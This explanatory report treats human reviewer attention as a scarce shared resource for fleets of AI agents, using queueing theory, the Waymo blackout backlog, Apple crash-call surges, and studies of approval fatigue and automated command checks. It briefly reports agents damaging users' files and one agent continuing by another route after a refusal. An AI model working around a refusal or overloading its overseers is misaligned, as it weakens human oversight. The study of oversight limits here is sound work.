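# Human attention as a shared resource for fleets of AI agents that escalate

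## Many AI agents, few human reviewers

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, searching files, and sending messages to people or other agents. One person can run several at once, each on its own task. Much of the time none of them needs anything from that person, but sometimes several need a response at once. Suppose an engineer is running five coding agents. One asks which of two database designs to use, another asks for permission to delete a directory, and a third reports that a test server is exposing passwords. The other two have finished and are waiting for someone to check their work. All five requests are reasonable, but the engineer can read only one at a time.

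Each of the five is an *escalation*, in which an agent asks a person for an answer, an approval or a decision. Whoever responds is a *reviewer*, whatever their job title. The people who respond to the same agents form a *reviewer pool*, and all the agents that draw on that pool, whoever runs them, form a *fleet*.

Escalations take four common forms, and delay affects each differently. With a *clarifying question*, the agent asks for a fact or preference it lacks. It can often guess instead, but it may then build the wrong thing. With a *request for permission*, the agent has chosen an action but may not take it alone, so the action has to wait. An *alert* tells a person about a problem, such as the exposed passwords, that may get worse during the delay whether or not the agent keeps working. With *finished work awaiting review*, the agent can start on something else, but nobody can use the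 work until a person accepts it, and reading it may take far longer than answering a question.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops work. Researchers had Claude, the company's AI model, classify the reasons in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, each running from a person's instruction to the moment the agent stopped. In 35% of cases the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, so clarifying questions made up nearly half. It stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results in another 21%, because it lacked credentials or access in 12%, and to get approval before an action in 11%. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

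Permission requests are the easiest kind of escalation to switch off. By default, Claude Code requires the user to approve every action. Newer users turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They probably used some of the attention they saved on approvals to watch what the agent was doing.

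### Attention as a common pool

Economists call something a *common-pool resource* when many users can draw on it and whatever one takes is gone for the rest. Fisheries and irrigation canals are the standard examples, largely because of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's work. Reviewer attention fits the description well. While the engineer spends four minutes on the database question, the report about the passwords goes unread. Any agent in the fleet can take those four minutes by printing a question and stopping. The agent usually can't see what else is in the reviewer's inbox, so it can't see the delay its question causes there (the question's *congestion cost*).

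Human attention is in some ways harder to manage than fish stocks. Reviewers can't save unused attention from a quiet hour on Monday for a busy one on Tuesday. Heavy use can also make their remaining attention less effective, because people who face many similar requests tend to start approving them without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue.

When one organisation employs the reviewers and runs all the agents, every escalation takes up its own staff's time and it benefits from every answer. It therefore has a reason to weigh the two against each other, and the authority to cut off any agent that escalates too much. The reviewers' time is a common pool only while the organisation leaves access to it open, which it may do for long periods. A team that launches twenty agents gets their output, while the interruptions may fall on a security or legal reviewer two departments away. Unless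 someone tracks the reviewers' time, the team has no reason to limit escalations.

The problem is different when agents from many owners share the same reviewers. The maintainers of an open-source software project, for example, may accept bug reports and proposed changes from anyone, including agents. Each owner gains if the maintainers read their agent's report, but the maintainers do the work of reading it. They can stop accepting submissions, but that also shuts out the good reports. They have no way to tell a stranger's agent to ask less often, and an owner who holds back has no assurance that the others will. A manager could impose limits inside a company, but an open project needs a gatekeeper or an agreement among people who may never have heard of each other.

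### The scale in 2026

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines how work has changed inside the company. According to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the study used employment records, AI-use telemetry, output measures, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, hiring scorecards and 17 in-depth interviews. Anthropic is not a typical employer, because it sells the agents its staff use, and an employee quoted in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes an "eternal pressure" there to use Claude for everything. (The article's title is another employee's description of the job.) The study's figures are therefore best read as an early case of heavy use.

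Agents' combined working hours overtook those of employees in March 2026, counting both the agents that employees direct and those that run on their own. By August, the directed, interactive agents alone worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), a film and article about the study, describes the method. The researchers added up the running time of interactive sessions, leaving out any wait longer than 30 minutes, and compared the total with employees' hours, assuming each employee worked 40 hours a week. If the total included shorter waits, part of the six hours is waiting time. The ratio would be somewhat lower if employees worked more than 40 hours a week.

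The ratio implies roughly 240 agent-hours per employee per week (six times 40 hours). A week has 168 hours, so each employee had on average about 1.4 interactive sessions running at any moment, day and night. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the staff at more than 3,500 in October, which would mean around 5,000 sessions at an average moment and many more in the middle of a working day. These figures exclude agents that run without a person directing them. Sub-agents complicate the count further. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes agents that delegate dozens of separate tasks to others. The article covers Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 proposal that AI companies publicly measure three things: the oversight of agents, the share of research that AI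 performs, and the allocation of computing power.

In the workforce study's interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person to give an instruction, confirm a result or say what to do next. That is four hours of waiting for every hour of work. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce.

The conclusion may well be right, but the 80% is weaker support for it than it looks, because elapsed time includes nights. If an agent works for two hours and waits for one during the day, the waiting share is 33%. If the engineer then goes home with a question open, adding 15 hours of waiting, the share rises to 89%, although the engineer was never overloaded. Without a cut-off like the 30 minutes in the 6-to-1 ratio, the figure partly reflects the hours when people are asleep. It can also include sessions where the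 agent has finished and the person hasn't thought of the next task.

Agents also wait for things other than people. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night in which coding agents built eleven features of a phone app, one after another, over 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time, even though the agents never had to wait for a person, because another agent approved the plans and merged the results. The remaining time included test runs, builds and checks in a phone simulator. One developer's night is thin evidence about agents in general, but it suggests that agents might still spend time waiting even if their reviewers were quicker.

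*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An idle employee still draws a salary, but an idle agent generates no text, so an hour of waiting may cost almost nothing if its owner pays by the amount of text the model processes. The harm from a delay depends on the task. Cleaning up old code can wait a few days but the exposed passwords can't, and an average over all sessions doesn't show this difference. The agents do little to signal it either. One engineer in the study compared them to children who sound equally alarmed about a juice box and a bleeding finger.

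The reading burden is better evidence of scarcity, because it does not depend on the clock. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents wrote in a week, at 0.75 words per token (the unit in which models process text) and 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
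|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who read around the clock would get through about 40% of it. Nobody needs to read all of it, because much of an agent's output is intermediate and of no interest once the task is done. But 250 words a minute is a pace for ordinary prose, and a lawyer checking a contract clause or an engineer checking code for a security hole will read more slowly. Ordinary users also get a lot of output. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions covered by Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each prompt led on average to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take nearly ten minutes to read. The users best able to judge the output also had the most to review.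 Those whom the classifier rated as experts got 3,200 words per prompt, compared with roughly 600 for novices.

Employees at Anthropic have responded by putting more effort into managing agents, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". It includes writing standing instructions, building dashboards, having one agent review another, and in one case building an agent that sorts other agents' requests. Meta-work rose from about 10% of interactive Claude sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and was 29% in the infrastructure group. These are shares of sessions, not of the working day. Some of this work should reduce the number of questions that reach a person, but for now it takes time from the people who answer them. Meetings also take time from them, and the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company has grown.

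### Load, capacity and fan-out

Judging whether a fleet has too few reviewers requires three quantities. *Load* is the rate at which escalations arrive. *Capacity* is the number of escalations the reviewer pool can handle properly in a given time. It excludes escalations approved without proper review, because reviewers could clear any queue by approving everything in it. *Utilisation* is load divided by capacity.

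If ten agents each escalate three times an hour, the load is 30 cases an hour. A reviewer who needs four minutes per case can handle 15 an hour, so utilisation (load divided by capacity) is 2, and after four hours 60 cases are waiting. A second reviewer lowers utilisation to 1, but queues will still form because escalations arrive in clumps, which causes queues well before utilisation reaches 1.

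Better agents do not necessarily reduce the load on people, because people run more agents when each one needs less help. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session inside Anthropic fell from 5.4 to 3.3, a drop of almost 40%, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But an employee who went from one session to two over the same months would have gone from 5.4 interventions to 6.6. If the number of sessions grows by more than about 64%, total interventions rise.

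Researchers who study the supervision of robots worked out a limit of this kind two decades ago. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), considered how many robots one person could control at once and called the number *fan-out*. Put in terms of agents:

fan-out = (time an agent runs unattended ÷ time it needs from a person) + 1

If an agent runs for 25 minutes and then needs a person for 5, the person can attend to five other agents for 5 minutes each while it runs and return just as it stops. The six agents together need 30 minutes of attention in every 30-minute cycle, so fan-out is the fleet size at which one reviewer's utilisation reaches 1.

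Under this formula, longer unattended runs may not raise fan-out. If an agent runs for 50 minutes instead of 25 but leaves twice as much work to check, the person needs 10 minutes instead of 5, and fan-out is still six. Fan-out rises only if review time grows more slowly than running time. In the Claude Code figures, the median turn in early 2026 lasted about 45 seconds, and reading the average output of a turn in full takes nearly ten minutes, which gives a fan-out of about 1.1. This compares a median from one sample with a mean from another, so the exact value means little. But people who keep half a dozen agents running on turns like these are clearly not reading everything.

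Fan-out also assumes that agents never need help at the same moment. In the example, the six agents stop in turn, 5 minutes apart, so none has to wait. If all six stop together, the average wait is 12.5 minutes, and the last agent waits 25, as long as it had been running. If the reviewer takes them in no particular order, the agent that found the passwords could be last.

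## How sensible escalation by each agent overloads the reviewers

An agent that works alone for one person can decide whether to ask by comparing two costs. If it acts without asking, it may make a mistake that someone has to put right. If it asks, the person spends time on the answer. It should escalate when:

chance of error × loss from an error > cost of asking

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) turn this into a threshold on confidence. The agent should escalate if its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ loss from an error). If the loss from an error is four times the cost of asking, the threshold is 75%.

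They also measured when eight language models escalate, using records of human decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. For each case, they told the model how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-mini mostly went ahead unless that accuracy was below about 54%, while four other models mostly escalated below 91%. Swapping one model for another can therefore change how much work reaches the reviewers, even if the tasks stay the same.

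The rule also depends heavily on the penalty an agent assigns to asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) analyzes a robot that can either try the repair it thinks is right or first ask a person, who answers correctly 80% of the time. If a wrong repair carries a penalty of 10 and asking carries a penalty of 3, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 59% sure of its diagnosis. If the penalty for asking is 6, the threshold drops to 24%, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

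When a lone agent escalates, it mostly takes up a few minutes of somebody's time. In a fleet, escalating also delays every other case that needs the same reviewer, and the rule for when a lone agent should escalate doesn't account for that delay.

### One reviewer and thirty agents

Suppose a reviewer handles 20 cases an hour, at an average of three minutes each, and 30 agents share that reviewer. The simplest model of a queue assumes that cases arrive at random and independently, that review times vary randomly around their average, and that the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. The average time from escalation to answer, including the review itself, is then:

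average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − load)

If each agent escalates 0.5 times an hour, the load is 15 cases an hour and an average case takes 1 ÷ (20 − 15) hours, or 12 minutes. The table shows what happens as the agents escalate a little more often, and its last column gives the congestion cost.

| Escalations per agent per hour | Load (cases per hour) | Average time per case | Delay to all other cases from one more escalation |
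|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 12 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 0.6 | 18 | 30 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| 0.65 | 19.5 | 2 hours | 78 hours |
| 0.7 | 21 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Between the top and bottom rows, each agent goes from asking every two hours to every 86 minutes. Someone watching a single agent would hardly notice the change.

The same formula also gives the delay that each extra case adds. Multiplying the load by the average time gives the total delay that the fleet accumulates in each hour of operation, which is load ÷ (capacity − load). The slope of that expression, capacity ÷ (capacity − load)², is the extra delay per extra case. At 18 cases an hour, this is 20 ÷ 4, or five hours. The agent that asked waits for half an hour of it, and the others together wait for 4.5 hours. The share that falls on others always equals utilisation, here 90%, so an agent that counts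 only its own wait misses a larger share of the added delay when the reviewer is busier.

A three-minute case can add 4.5 hours to the total waiting time because it delays every case behind it, including those that arrive later, until the reviewer catches up. At 90% utilisation, that can take most of a day. The 4.5 hours is equivalent to 90 cases each waiting three minutes longer.

Long cases delay others disproportionately. *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes* (2022) shows that, in a first-come queue, the expected total delay a customer causes others is a quadratic function of that customer's service time. In the example at 18 cases an hour, a case that takes exactly three minutes delays the others by about 4.3 hours in total, while one that takes 30 minutes delays them by about 63 hours, nearly fifteen times as much for ten times the work.

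Counting the delay that an escalation causes to other cases greatly raises the lone agent's threshold for asking. Suppose a mistake is as bad as losing two hours of the reviewer's time, and an hour's delay to any case is a tenth as bad as losing an hour of the reviewer's time. At 18 cases an hour, asking uses 0.05 reviewer-hours for the review, and the agent's own half-hour wait is equivalent to another 0.05. An agent that counts only these should ask when its chance of error exceeds 5%. The delay to others adds 0.45, which raises the threshold to 27.5%. If every agent adopted the higher threshold, though, the load would fall and each escalation would delay other cases less, so the best threshold for the fleet lies somewhere between the two.

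The formula gives a long-run average, which a queue near capacity takes a long time to reach. At 19.5 cases an hour, a reviewer starting with an empty inbox would work for hundreds of hours before the average settled at two hours. At 21, the backlog eventually grows by only about one case an hour. A team can therefore exceed its reviewers' capacity and see little wrong for days. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of failure "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any specific system failure.

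The example also assumes that agents keep working and raising new cases while old ones wait. That fits alerts and finished work, but an agent that needs permission may have to stop. If all 30 agents stop whenever they ask, the queue can never hold more than 30 cases. At 0.7 escalations per hour of work, a case is resolved in only about 15 minutes on average, with four or five agents idle at any moment.

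The owner may respond to the idle agents by launching more. With 40 agents instead of 30, an average case takes 35 minutes and almost 12 agents are idle. The ten extra agents raise the number working by fewer than three, because 30 was already about the reviewer's fan-out.

### Naor's theorem

In 1969 the operations researcher Pinhas Naor studied a general version of this problem, in which people decide for themselves whether to join a queue. In his model, customers arrive at random at a single server, who serves them in order of arrival. They all value the service equally and lose the same amount from an hour of waiting. Each customer sees how many people are already there, then either leaves or joins and stays until served.

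Each customer joins the line if it is shorter than some threshold and otherwise leaves. *Distributionally Robust Observable Strategic Queues* (2022) restates Naor's main result that customers choose a threshold at least as high as the one that is best for all of them together, and so tend to join more often than they should. They do this because they ignore the delay they cause to customers who arrive later.

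The reviewer who receives 18 cases an hour shows how large the gap can be. Suppose an answer is worth an hour of waiting. Someone who finds 19 cases already there will be finished in 20 × 3 minutes, or one hour, and so breaks even by joining. People left to themselves therefore join until the system holds 20 cases. But the net benefit to the whole group, after subtracting everyone's waiting, is highest if they stop at six. With a limit of six, about 10% of arrivals leave without an answer, and the others get theirs in just under ten minutes on average. With a limit of 20, 1.4% leave, but the average time rises to 22 minutes and the net benefit is 17% lower.

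Naor's remedy was a toll. In this example, a toll equivalent to 40 minutes of waiting makes joining worthwhile for the sixth person in line (18 + 40 minutes) but not the seventh (21 + 40), so people who think only of themselves stop joining at the right point.

However, *A Characterization of Universally Optimal Queueing Regimes* (2024) notes that the right toll depends on the random behaviour of the queue, the value of the service and the cost of waiting, so whoever sets it has to know all three. The paper also describes an alternative that Refael Hassin proposed in 1985, in which new arrivals never go to the back. Whoever is last then delays nobody by staying, and has good reason to leave once the wait is no longer worthwhile.

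Several of Naor's assumptions fail for AI agents, mostly in ways that make the overload worse. His customers can see the queue and decline to join when it is long. Most agents can't see it, so they escalate at the same rate whether two cases are waiting or two hundred. His customers also lose something by waiting, whereas an idle agent may cost its owner almost nothing. In Naor's model, as the cost of waiting approaches zero, the line that people are willing to join grows without limit.

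His customers are also rational, whereas language models often aren't when deciding whether to ask for help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) let seven models either answer a question themselves or consult an expert, with a penalty for waiting. All seven sometimes asked for help even when this guaranteed a lower score. At the highest penalty, they asked for help between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time, depending on the model. An agent that ignores such a penalty may well ignore a toll too.

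Some models do respond to penalties. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of escalating, and measured how often they made the choice with the lower penalty. The statement barely changed Qwen3.5-9B's rate, from 62.0% to 63.9%. It raised GPT-5-mini's from 64.7% to 75.8%, and to 87.1% when the model also reasoned for longer. A toll on escalation might therefore change one agent's behavior but not another's in the same fleet.

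Agents can also use too little of a shared resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found that this happened even when the agents shared evidence that more of the resource was available. If the same thing happens with reviewers, a fleet that learned to escalate less during a busy spell might continue to do so after more reviewers came on duty, and some cases that needed a person would not reach one.

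Naor also assumed that every customer has the same stake in being served. In a fleet, a toll that deters an agent from asking about code style should not deter it from reporting exposed passwords, provided it recognises how serious the exposure is. Naor's server also works equally well however long the line gets, whereas people work less well as the line grows.

### When every copy asks at once

Both Naor's model and the simple queue assume that customers arrive independently. This is reasonable for shoppers but doubtful for a fleet in which every agent is a copy of the same model with the same instructions. If a website changes its login page or a shared password expires, every agent that depends on it runs into the same problem. Since the copies tend to be unsure about the same things, they are likely to escalate at the same time.

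The average load can look safe while this happens. The 30 agents that each ask once every two hours create a load of 15 cases an hour. If they ask independently, the average case takes 12 minutes, and the chance that ten or more of them ask in any given five minutes is less than one in a million. If all 30 instead ask at the same moment once every two hours, the load is still 15 an hour and utilisation is still 75%, but the reviewer needs 90 minutes to clear each batch and the average case takes over 46 minutes. The reviewer then has nothing to do for half an hour.

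An organisation that plans for the average number of escalations in its logs will have too few reviewers in an emergency, because logs from a quiet month don't show how many agents would escalate at once. The two best-documented surges of this kind involved robotaxis and phones, not language models, but in both, thousands of machines ran the same software and depended on a small group of people.

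### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In uncertain cases, a car could send a request to a remote assistance worker to confirm that it was safe to cross, and then wait for the reply.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment. The rule had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but the company acknowledged a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog that delayed some replies.

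According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the first lights failed at around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 PM, the requests rose well above their usual volume and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at dark intersections while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo had begun to recall some cars at about 3 PM because its own facilities had lost power, and it suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM.

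Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. That is about two stops per car, though some accounts of the day misreport the figure as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The count also includes stops with other causes, such as traffic jams and other people's erratic driving. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

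The delays also affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo's fleet. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a city 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders. The city's emergency management director told a hearing that city staff called the hotline 31 times in all, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The county's transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026) reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

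In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one worker for every 43 cars. This can work well on an ordinary day, because the workers only answer requests from cars and few cars need help at once. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, described the problem as an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars (Fortune, 2025).

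According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so the order in which workers freed them could matter. Remote assistance that treats each car as a separate problem may not account for this.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out. The company's director of product management told a city hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to ask about the lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). A person can now decide once for the whole fleet instead of answering each car separately.

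### Crash calls from the ski slopes

In September 2022 Apple added crash detection to its new iPhones and watches. If a device detects what seems to be a severe car crash, it sounds an alarm and calls the emergency services unless the owner cancels during a countdown. For a single phone this is a good rule, because the owner may be unconscious and a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of a dispatcher's time. If missing a real crash does ten thousand times as much harm as making a call, then under the lone agent's rule the phone should call even when the chance of a real crash is only slightly above one in ten thousand.

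That winter the devices repeatedly registered skiers' falls and sudden stops as car crashes. Many skiers, wearing helmets and thick clothing, didn't notice the alarm. In December The Colorado Sun reported that the 911 centre in Summit County, Colorado, had received 71 automated calls from the county's four ski areas in one weekend, none of them an emergency. Dispatchers rang back each time, and if nobody answered, a deputy asked the ski patrol to check the location. The centre handled calls in order of arrival, so a false alarm could delay a real one.

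Automated calls to the centre rose from 111 in November to 338 in December and 524 in January, according to Eastman in *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. December averaged about 11 calls a day, while the weekend of 71 calls averaged more than three times that. The calls came in bunches because good snow and weekend crowds put thousands of identical devices on the same slopes.

The New York Times' *‘My Watch Thinks I’m Dead’* (2023) describes a Sunday morning at the centre when 11 of 30 calls came from crash detection. Dispatchers often had to put other callers on hold, including people with real emergencies, to check whether an automated call was genuine. Amid the false alarms, they were trying to get help to a 78-year-old driver who was having trouble breathing. A sheriff's sergeant who would normally have been on patrol spent the morning at his desk, trying to reach skiers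 who hadn't answered.

The harm is less clear than in San Francisco, because none of these reports identifies a patient who suffered from a delay. In December the sheriff of neighbouring Grand County told The Colorado Sun that the calls were time-consuming but had not affected dispatch operations. Some crash calls were also real. That month two iPhones called Vail's dispatchers at the same time, and both owners had been in a car crash. Simultaneous calls can come from many devices making the same mistake or from one serious event affecting several people.

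By late December, The New York Times reported, the Grand County sheriff had changed his mind and told dispatchers to ignore automated calls from the slopes if nobody was on the line. None had been a real emergency, and he thought a passer-by would usually report a badly hurt skier. This protected the dispatchers' time, but an unconscious skier with no one nearby would now get no help from the feature Apple designed for that situation.

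The feature gave Apple a selling point, but the counties paid to answer the calls. The interim director of the Summit County centre said Apple should run its own call centre if it wanted the feature. Maintainers of open-source projects are in a similar position when strangers' agents send them code to review.

### Agents with a single owner

One objection is that Naor's customers are rivals, while a company's agents all work for the same owner. Because the agents have no interests of their own, they should have no reason to overuse the reviewers.

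But common ownership doesn't give agents a common objective. Developers usually instruct or train an agent to complete its own task. If asking makes success more likely, and nothing in the agent's instructions or training counts the delay to others, it will behave much as a selfish customer would. In the example at 18 cases an hour, it has reason to ask even if the answer is worth only slightly more than its own half-hour wait and the reviewer's three minutes, although asking delays the owner's other agents by a total of 4.5 hours.

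Agents that shared an objective would still need to know the state of the queue. One more escalation adds a total of 36 minutes to the other agents' waits when the load is 15 cases an hour, and 78 hours when it is 19.5. An agent that doesn't know the load can't judge whether its question justifies the delay, however much weight it is told to give the other agents' work.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a single controller that makes every decision for all the agents and tries to minimise their total cost, so there is no conflict of interest. If the controller values each task as though it had a person to itself, it still "tends to ask too often and search too little". The overload comes from ignoring congestion, which a single owner can do as easily as many separate owners.

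Waymo's reviewers fell behind even though a single company owned the cars, wrote their software and ran the remote assistance service. Single ownership did make the problem easier to fix, because Waymo could update the whole fleet. In Colorado, the dispatchers had to ask Apple for changes, and Aspen Mountain put up signs at its lift lines asking skiers to update their devices or turn the feature off.

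## How the quality of review falls as requests pile up

A reviewer who falls behind can catch up by reading less. In the earlier example, a reviewer who took three minutes per case and received 21 cases an hour fell further behind every hour. If the same reviewer takes two minutes per case, capacity appears to rise to 30 an hour, and the average time from escalation to answer drops to under seven minutes. That is a shorter wait than at 18 cases an hour with three-minute reviews, but some of the approvals are now mistakes.

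An organisation can't detect approval fatigue from its waiting times, because clicking "approve" takes a second whether or not anyone has read the request. A reviewer can receive a dangerous request promptly and still approve it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weaknesses in human review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 (some reports count in both groups), the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything. A careful, rested reviewer might have approved it too, so fatigue doesn't explain every bad approval.

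### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people review commands. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

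The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, which screens each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well at any point in a session.

The testers would have added little to the automated check. They refused only six of the commands it let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937 and missed 110. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that this one still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

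It is hard to know how far the 13.6% applies outside the test. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, which may have made them careless. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands either the testers or the check refused.

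The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the dangerous command at random. If it came later for testers who clicked through prompts quickly, the late group would contain more careless people, and the catch rate would fall even if nobody got tired. Random placement would largely solve this, unless careful testers tended to finish before their fiftieth prompt.

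Dangerous prompts were also rare in every session. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and may give it less attention even when not tired. A break would help with fatigue, but it wouldn't change that expectation.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This fits the trial, but users chose their own settings, and people working on riskier systems may have preferred to approve commands themselves.

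### Commands and plans

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Telling good approvals from bad ones requires something like the trial, where someone knows which command is dangerous.

The same product's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some requests. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a permission prompt often interrupts the work with a line of code. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different one, so some of the gap between 39% and 3% may reflect taste rather than closer reading.

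According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned the prompts off for a session or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start without prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because they may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver. Refusing can also be frustrating. One practitioner turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

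Reviewers may not notice when their own attention slips, so asking them whether they are still paying attention is a poor way to find out. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed the visible checks, and sometimes passed them despite a defect. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others misread evidence of it.

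### A model of a tiring reviewer

If people review less well as requests pile up, escalating more actions could let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models how this might happen, borrowing the idea of a tiring reviewer from earlier work on policies that learn when to defer to people. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

r(l) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, l − C))

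In this formula, l is the number of escalations the reviewer has handled so far, and C is the number they can handle before their work gets worse. C is a count, although this report usually uses "capacity" to mean a rate. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum, r_min, at 0.2. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 cases, 80% at the 35th case, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onward. The model doesn't include breaks, so a tired reviewer never recovers.

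Turan applied this curve to 125 actions that a coding agent might take. He chose mostly hard cases, such as disguised attacks and harmless actions that looked alarming. He labelled 42 safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups, 83 actions, as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. A guard, the program that decides what to escalate, sends a person every action that scores at or above a threshold and lets the rest run.

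Danger can get through this system in two ways. The guard may give a dangerous action a low score and let it run, or it may escalate the action to a reviewer who is too tired to catch it. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of error but increases the second. Turan tried different thresholds and calculated how much of the danger got through at each:

| Cases before quality falls (C) | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when escalating everything |
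|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When C is 25, the safest guard escalates 80 of the 125 actions. Escalating all 125 lets through about 12 additional dangerous actions.

Extra escalations do harm because they use up attention that later cases need, much as an escalation in a queue uses up other agents' time. Suppose the guard escalates everything and someone adds one harmless action at the front. Each of the 40 cases on the sloping part of the curve becomes two percentage points less likely to get a proper review. Since two-thirds of Turan's actions are dangerous, the expected number of dangerous actions caught falls by about 0.5. If only 1% were dangerous, it would fall by less than 0.01.

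The result follows from the fatigue curve that Turan assumed, as he acknowledges. If the reviewer caught the same share of dangerous actions at any load, escalating everything would always be safest, because the reviewer can catch only the dangerous actions that the guard escalates. The labels are also debatable. Turan had a language model label the actions in the role of three different reviewers, and it labeled 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one.

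The Anthropic trial supports part of the assumed curve. The testers' catch rate fell by about 70% between the early and late prompts, close to the 80% fall that Turan assumes. But two figures aren't enough to tell whether people work equally well up to some capacity or get worse from the first prompt, and fatigue may not have caused the fall.

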